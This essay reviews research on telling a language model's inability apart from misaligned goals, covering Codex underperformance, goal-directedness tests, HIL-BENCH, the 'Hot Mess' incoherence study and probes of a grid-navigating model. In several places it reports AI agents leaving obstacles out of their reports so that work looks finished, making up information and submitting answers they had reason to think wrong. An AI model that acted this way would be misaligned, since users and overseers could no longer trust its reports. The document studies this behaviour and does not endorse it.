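"Capable" covers abilities that a model doesn't normally show. A model is capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by changing the prompt, editing its internals, or training it on far less data than it originally learned from. The technique must draw out an existing ability, not add a new one. A model is also capable of a task if it can do another task that requires the first.

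To apply the test, Chen and colleagues gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. The example solutions were either all correct or all subtly wrong, with mistakes such as counting one step too far. Codex wrote worse code after the wrong solutions. Since the problems were the same, it could have written better code than it did. The gap was wider for larger models. Telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

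Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned. They gave good evidence for the first condition, but for the second they only assumed that a little training would teach the model to recognise the instruction. They also considered whether the buggy examples were so unfamiliar that Codex could not write good code after seeing them, which would be an inability rather than misalignment. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the public code that Codex learned from contains many similar bugs.

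They suggest that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue a text in the style of its training data than as trying to help. That description predicts the result well. But Codex would meet their definition even if it were not trying to do anything, because the definition requires only a gap between ability and performance, whatever the cause.

### What it takes to be able

Such tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. When no prompt produces the better answer, the model may lack the ability, researchers may not have found the right prompt, or the model may be holding back.

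Success after extra training can also mislead, because the training may have taught the model the ability instead of revealing it. Suppose a model fails to translate into Welsh until it is trained on 50 example sentences. Fifty sentences are too few to learn Welsh from, so the model must have known most of it already. If it needs five million sentences, the training may have taught it the language. There is no sharp boundary between the two cases.

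The rule about other tasks has a different weakness. A language model could contain the information that an answer requires in a form that it can use for one task but not for another. Similarly, a fast typist uses the position of every key but may be unable to draw the keyboard from memory. Whether a model has this limitation depends on how it works internally.

According to many philosophers, people can do something if they would do it if they tried. Some have adapted this to language models by replacing trying with something an experimenter can check. On their account, a model can do a task if there are conditions, such as a suitable prompt, in which it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. If a model answers "12" when someone asks for 5 + 7, the experimenter varies the question. An answer directed at addition should change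 when the 7 becomes an 8, and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus". If the model is following an earlier instruction to answer "12" to everything, its answer won't change when the 7 becomes an 8, so its correct answer to 5 + 7 is no evidence that it can add.

On this account, much safety training also mainly changes how often a model tries to write abuse, and has much less effect on how well it does so when it tries. A trained model rarely writes abuse, but an unusual prompt or a little further training often brings the abuse back. The account has more difficulty with a perfectly trained model that no prompt could lead to write abuse. It may still be true that this model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. One remedy is to count a model as able only if it has a real chance of taking some action that would lead to success.

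This definition of ability requires an observer to know what a model is aiming at before counting a failure as an inability. A wrong answer can reveal the aim, so the definition need not be circular. A model that answers 13 to 5 + 7 and 14 to 5 + 8 is trying to add, although both answers are one too high. It can try in this sense without an internal representation of a goal. But varying the question can't distinguish two aims that would lead to the same answers in every variation, as with the self-defeating and B-seeking robots. The philosophers who propose the account accept that researchers may then have to look inside the model.

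### How much of its ability a model uses

Chen and colleagues showed that a model fell short of its ability, but they did not measure by how much in a way that allows a comparison between models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define *goal-directedness* as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it with this formula:

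GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (predicted performance − random performance)

Predicted performance is the best average result that any policy with the model's capabilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of what it can do, and 0 means it does no better than choosing at random. A model that does a task badly can still score 1 if it could not have done better.

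The tasks involve simulated blocks, three to five at a time, with heights between 5 and 10 cm:

- In *information gathering*, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.
- In *cognitive effort*, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
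- In *plan and execute*, it also has to build the two towers, step by step. One action in five turns into a random one, and one status message in five comes with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- The *combined* task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues test each ability separately to predict performance. For the first task, they ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. They simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. For the other tasks, they also test how many arrangements the model can think of, how accurately it evaluates them, whether it picks the best one, and whether it can build an arrangement someone else has chosen.

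Suppose the blocks are 10, 9, 8 and 5 cm tall. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 16 cm on average, and the tallest possible tower is 19 cm. A model estimates single heights so accurately that the simulated builder always reaches 19 cm. In the actual task, it measures only three arbitrary blocks and stacks the taller two. Its tower is 17 cm if it ignores the 10 cm block, 18 cm if it ignores the 9 cm block, and 19 cm otherwise, which averages 18.25 cm. Its goal-directedness is (18.25 − 16) / (19 − 16) = 0.75. A second model also averages 18.25 cm, but it scores 1 because its height estimates are so poor that the simulation predicts exactly that average.

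In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight. Most of the models tested were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the difference was within the margin of error.

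The models often fell short because they took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights to build a tower than when it only had to find a block's height. Repeated measurements matter when blocks are close in height. After one measurement each, an 8 cm block looks taller than a 9 cm block about 20% of the time, but after nine measurements each, the averages are in the wrong order less than 1% of the time. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any.

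Goal-directedness differed from skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a given arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks and, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

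### Is combining skills a skill?

A model that measures blocks well in isolation but badly as part of building a tower may not care enough about the tower, or it may be poor at organising a job with several parts. A good organiser knows how accurate each estimate has to be, and so measures two nearly equal blocks many times but an obviously short block only once. A model without this skill would do badly at any task with several steps, whatever its goal, so its poor measuring would be a capability limitation.

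Everitt and colleagues recognise the problem. Their method assumes that the model can work out how the subtasks fit together, and in the records the models nearly always had the right general approach. But in three of the four tasks, they needed a hint that the first arrangement they came up with might not be the best.

The effect of encouragement is better evidence. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The first message improved its towers and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Neither message gave any information about measuring or stacking, so the model must have had some ability it was not using. But even with encouragement, its performance stayed far below the prediction, and a missing skill could account for the remaining gap.

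A further experiment tested whether the models were getting lost in long conversations. In a single conversation, the researchers led the Gemini models through the task one part at a time, asking for the height of each block and then for the tower. The models usually did better than when they were given the whole task at once, so the length of the conversation is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. The improvement is what one would expect if the models were bad at organising the work, because the researchers had organised it for them.

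Briefly training a model on a different task with the same structure, such as finding the two heaviest parcels with an unreliable scale, would help to decide between the explanations. If a few examples are enough to make the model measure its blocks properly, it probably had the skill already. Without such a test, the result depends on which abilities one counts as relevant. If organising is one of them, a model that lacks it should be predicted to do badly, so its score rises towards 1.

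Everitt and colleagues also mention the possibility that the models had a second goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. An experimenter could devalue brevity, much as psychologists devalued the rats' food, by training a copy of the model with rewards that are as high for long answers as for short ones. If the copy measured more, the original had been trading accuracy for speed. Whether that counts as a misaligned goal depends on whether the standard is the developer's intention to get short answers or the user's intention to get a tall tower.

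### Unmentioned obstacles

The same question can arise in ordinary work. Suppose a coding agent often doesn't mention that something, such as a missing file, has blocked its work. Its developer adds an instruction to report obstacles, and the agent then leaves them out much less often.

The effect of the instruction would be good evidence about ability, because a sentence in a prompt can't teach a model to detect a missing file or to report it. Where the instruction corrected an omission, the agent must already have been able to do both. It could also tell when a user wanted to hear about obstacles, at least once someone said so. The omissions would therefore come close to meeting Chen and colleagues' definition of misalignment.

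Fuller reports after an instruction to include obstacles would be much weaker evidence of a goal. The agent may have been hiding the obstacles because work that looked finished had earned higher marks in training. It may also have had a poor idea of what belongs in a report, as a new employee might, in which case the instruction told it what the user wanted. Or it may have had a habit of describing only what it did. All three explanations predict that an instruction will help.

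Comparing which obstacles a model reports could show whether it wants its work to look good or has a habit of not mentioning problems. Some obstacles, such as a test that never ran, make the work look worse. Others, such as a file that the user forgot to attach, would excuse a poor result. A model that wants its work to look good has a reason to mention only the second kind, while a model with the habit would mention neither.

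Counting incidents would not distinguish inability from a misaligned goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with over 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Such a drop could come from a change in a model's goals or from a better understanding of what its users permit.

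### Agents that don't ask

An agent may also fail to mention an obstacle because it never noticed that information was missing. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 database and software tasks and removed three to five pieces of essential information from each, or made them unclear. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could question a simulated colleague, who supplied the missing information if the question was specific enough.

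As a control, the researchers also gave the agents all the information at the start. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, could ask | Software, full information | Software, could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
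| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

GPT-5.5 solved 27% of the database tasks and 32% of the software tasks when it could ask. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agents lack judgement, not capability. The control shows that they could usually write the code, but noticing that one lacks a crucial fact is also a skill. An agent would need it whatever its goal, even to corrupt the database. Most of this gap could therefore still come from limited capability.

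To find out how the agents failed, Trinh and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classify more than 3,600 records of failed attempts into three categories. In a *tool-use* failure, the agent omits a necessary tool call or makes it incorrectly. In a *logic* failure, it reasons badly. In an *alignment* failure, it pursues the wrong objective or makes up information. For the database tasks, with and without the chance to ask, the counts were 754 logic failures, 201 tool-use failures and 192 alignment failures.

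The classifier gave nearly the same results when it judged the same records again (κ = 0.928, where 1 is perfect agreement), but a biased classifier can also be consistent. Researchers checked random samples by hand and revised the rules until they found no more systematic disagreements, but they don't report how often people and the classifier agreed.

The alignment category contains very different cases. Asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge, apparently without noticing. This counts as pursuing the wrong objective, but a careless reader with the right goal would do the same. GPT-5.4 also used a database column called "economic_resilience" after reading that no such column existed. This second error is harder to explain as ignorance, although the model may have lost track of what it had read.

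Inability is least likely to explain the cases in which an agent had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned that a database task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. It submitted answers against the evidence in only nine attempts when it could not ask for help (45% of its alignment failures) and eight when it could (40%). In those eight, it had recognised a problem and had a colleague to ask, but it might have wanted to finish, or it might not have connected the problem with the possibility of asking.

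Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, on 120 tasks. It earned 0.3 points for each useful question and lost 0.1 for each useless or repeated one, with a bonus for the share of the gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more unseen tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved its questions in software tasks, and vice versa. By Chen and colleagues' standard, this is some evidence that the ability was already there. But the model could instead have learned a general skill from the training, and the result is only weak evidence about the larger models.

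### Errors that point in no direction

So far, each failure has had two main candidates for an explanation, a lack of ability and a different goal. A third is that the model's behaviour varies so much that it isn't consistently pursuing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research programme run by Anthropic, tried to measure how much of a model's error is of this kind. They asked each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

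error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options and A is correct. One model always picks B. Another picks A 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. Each answer can be written as a vector with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If error is the average squared distance from the correct answer's vector, the first model has an error of 2, all of it from bias. The second has an error of 1.2, of which 0.48 is bias² and 0.72 is variance. Its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is therefore 0.72/1.2 = 0.6.

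Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Their main results were these:

- Error-incoherence was higher for questions on which a model reasoned longer or took more actions. This was also true within a single question, when they compared a model's longer attempts with its shorter ones.
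- Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be more incoherent, though this trend was noisy.
- When the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function, increasing the size of the network reduced bias faster than variance. The larger networks seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.
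- Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, and left the bias unchanged.

They conclude that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Bias in this measure includes both inability and misaligned goals, although Hägele and colleagues' blog summary contrasts incoherence with "systematic misalignment". In the programming tasks, the error depends on which tests the model's code passes. If the code passes a particular test in a share p of attempts, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 1 − p. The bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence for that test, which is the variance divided by the error, is p. A model that never passes scores 0, whether it lacks the skill or is failing deliberately. A model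 that improves from passing 20% of the time to passing 80% becomes four times as "incoherent".

The score does give some information beyond the average success rate. If one model passes each of two tests half the time, and another always passes the first test and never the second, both have an average of 50%, but the first model scores 0.5 and the second scores 0. The first model has shown that it can pass both tests, so its failures are lapses, while the second may be unable to pass the test it always fails.

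Soon after publication, RobertM (2026) argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper switched between its technical definition of "incoherence" and the everyday meaning, and that its conclusions about future alignment would have been unjustified whatever the results. A commenter on the post added that the share of error due to variance has little to do with whether a system reasons incoherently. The conference abstract calls this measure "incoherence", while another version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

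*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment does not settle the conclusion, because it only sorts questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could produce both the long reasoning and the scattered answers. Hägele and colleagues partly answer this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question, but a model may reason longer in one attempt because it has already gone wrong. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic observation but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

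The choice of tasks limits the result further. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks did not differ meaningfully from the intended ones, and they expect that bias could dominate where the objectives do differ. A model has little reason to prefer a wrong answer to a chemistry question, so finding mostly scattered errors there is little evidence about situations where a model might have something to gain. Their safety questions are more relevant. When they repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time, which is some evidence that it had no settled preference.

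But varied behaviour can also serve a single goal. The assistant who is hiding a mistake in the current contract might bring last year's contract on Monday, report on Tuesday that the cabinet is locked, and bring an empty folder on Wednesday. The variance in outcomes would be high, but the manager would learn more by noticing that nobody got to read the current contract on any of the three days.

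## Looking inside a language model that navigates a grid

A language model that goes the wrong way may have misread its surroundings, planned badly or not been trying to reach the destination. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by reading a model's internal activity. A wrong move might make sense given the model's internal map. If so, the model had the intended goal but a false belief, like the delivery robot whose record put parcel A behind the wrong door.

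### Mazes made of text

The model was GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released for anyone to run and examine. The researchers gave it square grids written as text, from 7 to 15 cells a side, with symbols for walls, open cells, the agent (A) and the goal (G). They instructed it to reach G in as few steps as possible. The model had the whole grid as input and chose one move at a time: up, down, left or right. The researchers used a search algorithm to find the best moves from each cell, so they could mark each of the model's moves as right or wrong. They varied the density of walls from 0, an open grid, to 1, a maze without loops.

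Arghal and colleagues had also tried hiding most of the grid until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, both kept retracing their steps and heading for known dead ends. The researchers set this version aside because it made inability hard to tell from a lack of goal-directedness.

On the visible grids, every move was right when there were no walls, and 66.6% were right at the highest wall density. Accuracy also fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect these results from a system with a steady goal and limited skill. A simple rule of always moving towards G would also work on open grids and fail among walls, but it would not include fetching a key. In one version where a locked door blocked the way, the model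 collected the key and reached the goal in every run.

When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves led towards the key. In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. That could amount to a second goal or to a habit. But the prompt for these grids explained how keys and doors work, and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open a door. If the model took this as an instruction to collect keys, it misunderstood its task, which is a capability limitation. One could check by telling the model in the prompt that the grid has no doors. If it still went out of its way for the key, misunderstanding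 would be a much less likely explanation.

### Drawing a map from a model's activity

A language model turns each *token*, a word or other small piece of text, into a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. A probe is trained to extract a particular fact from those numbers. Arghal and colleagues recorded the numbers at three tokens between the end of the prompt and the start of the model's reasoning, mainly in layer 15. They trained a probe to use these numbers and a cell's coordinates to classify the cell as agent, goal, wall or open. Running the trained probe on every cell produces a map of the grid.

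A nonlinear probe classified about 70% of cells correctly. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe labelled the true goal cell as the goal 83–99% of the time, but it often gave neighbouring cells the same label and missed many walls. The cell it rated most likely to be the goal was, on average, less than two steps from the true one.

Arghal and colleagues take the gap between the two probes as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. But the linear probe's design is enough to explain its failure. It scores each label by multiplying every input by a fixed weight and adding the results. Within one map, only the coordinates vary, so each label's score changes at a constant rate across the grid. If the probe labels two cells in the same row as open, it must therefore label every cell between them as open too. It could never show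 a goal with open cells on both sides, even if the model encoded one clearly.

The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the map comes from the nonlinear probe. That probe was trained on the correct answers, so it might have learned to build a map from numbers that the model never uses as one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods can leave it unclear whether a world model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. Training the same probe on the activity of a network with random weights would help. If the resulting maps were nearly as good, most of the map would be coming from the probe.

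Arghal and colleagues did check this for plans. They trained decoders of three sizes to predict the model's next ten moves, all at once, from its activity. The middle-sized decoder did best, whereas the largest should have if the decoders had been solving the maze themselves. After the model reasoned, the middle-sized decoder's accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, but the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. The researchers think that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the choice of the next move.

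The evidence for longer plans is weaker. The decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But routes across a grid often repeat the same move, so a decoder could beat random guessing without finding a plan.

### Wrong moves that are right on the map

For each step, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map from the model's activity, took the most likely cells for the agent and the goal, and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among these best moves. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that inaccurate or fuzzy representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, can explain a substantial share of the failures.

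| Density of walls | Moves right on the true grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Share of truly wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.6% | none were wrong |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Interpreting the 57.9% requires a baseline, which the paper does not give. On open ground, two of the four moves are usually best, such as up and right when the goal is above and to the right, but in a corridor only one is. A randomly chosen move would therefore be right between 25% and 50% of the time, depending on the map. The model's average is above this range, but its figure for the densest grids, where it made the most mistakes, is within it.

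However, the maps and the moves aren't random. The decoded maps usually resemble the true grid, so they should fit moves that are wrong on the true grid less often than arbitrary maps would. This makes 57.9% look more impressive, but the walls missing from the decoded maps make it look less so. Suppose the goal is four cells to the right, behind a wall. The model registers the wall but fails to plan a way around it, and moves right. If the probe misses the wall, moving right is best on the decoded map, so the move counts as an error of belief even though the belief was correct and the planning was poor.

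A fairer baseline would be how often the decoded map fits the wrong moves that the model could have made at the same step but didn't. If that rate is also 58%, the map does not help to explain the model's choice, but if it is only 20%, the case for false beliefs is much stronger.

Arghal and colleagues also report the reverse figure, the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that were right on the true grid. On the largest grids, about 21 of every 100 moves were wrong on the true grid and about 22 were wrong on the decoded map. In each case, about 13 of the wrong moves were right on the other map. On the smallest grids, one move in 100 was right only on the decoded map, and nearly nine were right only on the true grid. If the model were acting on the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the true grid does, but the true grid predicted them at least slightly better at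 every size.

The researchers attribute this result to choosing only the most likely cell, which discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed for the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the true grid did. They may be right, but extra positions also give a move more ways to count as best, so the fit would probably improve even if the model had no uncertainty.

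Misreading a wall and being unable to plan around one are both capability limitations. Accuracy falls steadily as grids get larger and denser, which already suggests that inability explains most of the wrong moves. A trustworthy map would help in choosing a repair, since a clearer picture of the grid should help a model that misreads it, and more time to reason should help one that plans badly.

### Knowing where the goal is and trying to get there

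Three claims about what the probes found are easy to confuse: that the model encodes the goal square's location, that it represents reaching that square as its goal, and that this representation causes its moves.

There is good evidence that the model encodes at least the rough position of the goal square. This is unsurprising, because the prompt contains the whole grid and the model usually reaches G.

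The map probes do not test whether the model represents reaching G as its goal. If the prompt had asked it to stay as far from G as possible, or to count the walls, the same kind of probe might have located G just as well. A better test for a goal would keep the grid fixed, change the instruction and see what changes inside the model. The decoded plans come closer to showing a goal, but a plan to go right twice does not specify what the moves are for.

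To test whether the representation causes the model's moves, Arghal and colleagues used *activation patching*, which means copying activity from one run into another. They made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was best on both. Copying activity at layer 7, 15 or 23 alone never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying it at all layers at once did. According to the main text, this worked only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer, whereas the decoded maps came from tokens just before the reasoning. Copying every layer of the grid's tokens is also close to showing the model the other grid, so we can learn little from its success about any internal map or goal.

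The map may still guide the model's moves, despite the failure at single layers. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the relevant information is spread over many layers. The model also reasons in writing before it answers, and as it does so it can consult parts of the original grid that the edit did not change. But nobody has yet shown that the decoded map guides the moves, and the diagnosis of false belief depends on that. Even if someone moved the goal on the internal map and the model went to the new location, the edit might have given it either a new destination or a false belief about where the goal is, as with the maze network and its cheese.

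### Changing one word inside a robot

Newer work has had more success with edits at a single layer. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In one simulated scene, the instruction specified which of two black bowls to put on a plate, the one on a stove or the one on a wooden cabinet. Such models often ignore their instructions, and π0.5 succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across a set of similar tasks when given no instruction. The researchers therefore used only scenes in which the model rarely succeeded without an instruction.

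They edited the model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. The edit had three steps:

1. They found the features most specific to the word "stove" and those most specific to "wooden cabinet".
2. At the word "stove" in the instruction, they set the stove features to zero and the cabinet features to their usual values for "wooden cabinet".
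3. They left the text of the instruction as it was and let the robot act.

The robot put the bowl from the cabinet on the plate in 20 of 20 runs. When the researchers replaced the cabinet features with random ones, the robot never did this. When they switched from cabinet to stove, the same number of features redirected the robot in only 8 of 20 runs, but a larger set did so in all 20. A simpler method, which added twice the average difference between the two words' activity, worked in 8 to 10 out of 10 runs.

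The layer at which the edits were made may help explain why they worked in π0.5 and failed in the grid. In π0.5, replacing the activity of the goal word worked up to layer 6 when the word gave an object's location, but only up to layer 2 when it named the object. The earliest layer Arghal and colleagues tested by itself was layer 7. The two models differ too much to compare their layers directly, but the edits to GPT-OSS-20B might have been made at too late a layer.

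The edited activity helps specify which bowl should end up on the plate, and changing it sends the robot to the other bowl with its skills intact. This is closer to an internal goal representation than anything yet found in the grid model. One can still say that the robot wanted to follow its instruction all along but misread it. That description seems natural for edits at the first layer, where the activity is still close to the word itself. But it assumes that the robot has a standing goal of obedience behind the particular goals people give it, and the experiment provides no evidence for or against one.

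### Beliefs, goals and the limits of probes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why finding a concept in a network is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even a complete proposition, such as "a war has broken out", could be a belief, a goal or a supposition. These *propositional attitudes* can lead to very different behavior. Similarly, a state in the grid model that represents the agent being at G could be a prediction, a supposition or a goal.

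Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term challenge. A thought-logging system would list an AI's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. He thinks current methods are far from this, partly because of the evidence they use. Theories of what gives an inner state its content usually appeal to information, meaning what the state correlates with, or to use, meaning what it leads to. Probes rely mainly on information. They can be trained to detect beliefs about a grid because researchers know where the walls are and can label the examples. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals without independent evidence of what the goals are.

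In the experiment with the bowls, the researchers had such information because they wrote the instructions. A misaligned goal is a harder case because typically nobody has written it down.

Changing a network's internal activity can help show whether the network uses the information decoded from it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello and found that they could decode the board from its activity. When they altered the activity so that a black tile became a white one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network had something like a belief about the tile. The corresponding test for a desire is roughly whether the system acts in ways that would bring about the desired outcome if its beliefs were true. An experimenter needs to know the system's beliefs before applying this test, just as someone who only observes its behaviour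 does.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that probes can identify even beliefs. They contrast belief with *acceptance*, in which someone treats a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. For example, a lawyer may accept throughout a trial that a client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. A probe for truth could respond to both, so they would begin with behaviour in many contexts and use internal methods alongside it. The difference hardly matters for a model in a maze, because accepting that a wall is there would lead to the same moves as believing it.

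### Is there a goal to be found?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither behaviour nor internal states can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. One of their reasons is that goals can be described more or less specifically. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. Another reason is that most formal methods treat an agent as if it were alone. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and the calculations soon become impractical.

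They object to internal measures partly because two systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms, so a probe trained on one may not work on another. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the system. For example, a mouse can learn to search for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study of mice in which brain cells tracked progress through a task, and take this to show that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

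Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded. The experiment only weakly supports this, because separately trained networks can do the same job with different weights. An encoding of the goal might therefore be readable within one network even if it does not carry over to others. The edit to the robot succeeded within a single model, and it changed the model's activity instead of its weights. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points into two classes has a goal.

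The argument about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. GPT-OSS-20B might be trying to reach G, to reach G by the shortest route or to give the answer that a marker would approve, and on these grids all three goals would lead to much the same moves. But a diagnosis does not always need that much precision. If someone wants the bowl from the stove and an unedited robot skilfully fetches the one from the cabinet, knowing that the robot was after that bowl is useful, even if nobody can tell whether it wanted the bowl for its own sake. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people are open about the assumptions behind them.

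Interpretationists, who develop ideas like Dennett's, judge whether a system has beliefs and desires by how well these explain its behaviour, so they would not expect to find a goal in a particular place inside it. *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies this view to language models, which sometimes use new names to refer to new things. That is hard to explain if the models only pass on what people have written, but easier if they have intentions of their own.

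An interpretationist can say that GPT-OSS-20B wanted to reach G, because this explains its moves on open grids, its steady performance when the grid is rotated and its trip to fetch the key. A probe's failure to find a goal would not refute this. A decoded map would still be useful if it improved predictions of the model's moves, but the only map decoded so far predicts them slightly less well than the true grid does.

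*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) considers both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argues that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein think attributing beliefs and desires is easier for those who look for inner states than for interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but limited evidence about its behaviour. In the grid, however, the best evidence that GPT-OSS-20B was trying to reach G came from its moves, even though the researchers had complete access to its internals.

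### Why a world model is not yet a goal

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent must have an internal model of the world if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model because the world is its own best model. The theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, P. The agent receives a goal as input, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, or completing either of two such sequences.

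Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to n stages, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then someone who knows only its policy for each goal can work out every P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals with 51 stages, and at most 0.05 if it can handle 201. An agent guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.5) would need to handle 101 stages for the 0.1 limit to hold.

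In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times and must commit in advance to the door opening either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent robot commits to whichever is more likely. By varying the threshold of 30 and seeing where the robot's choice switches, an experimenter can estimate how often the door opens without examining the robot's internals.

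The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent can be optimal without any such knowledge, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy gives no information about the probabilities. For other agents, the theorem shows that a world model is implicit in the policy, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

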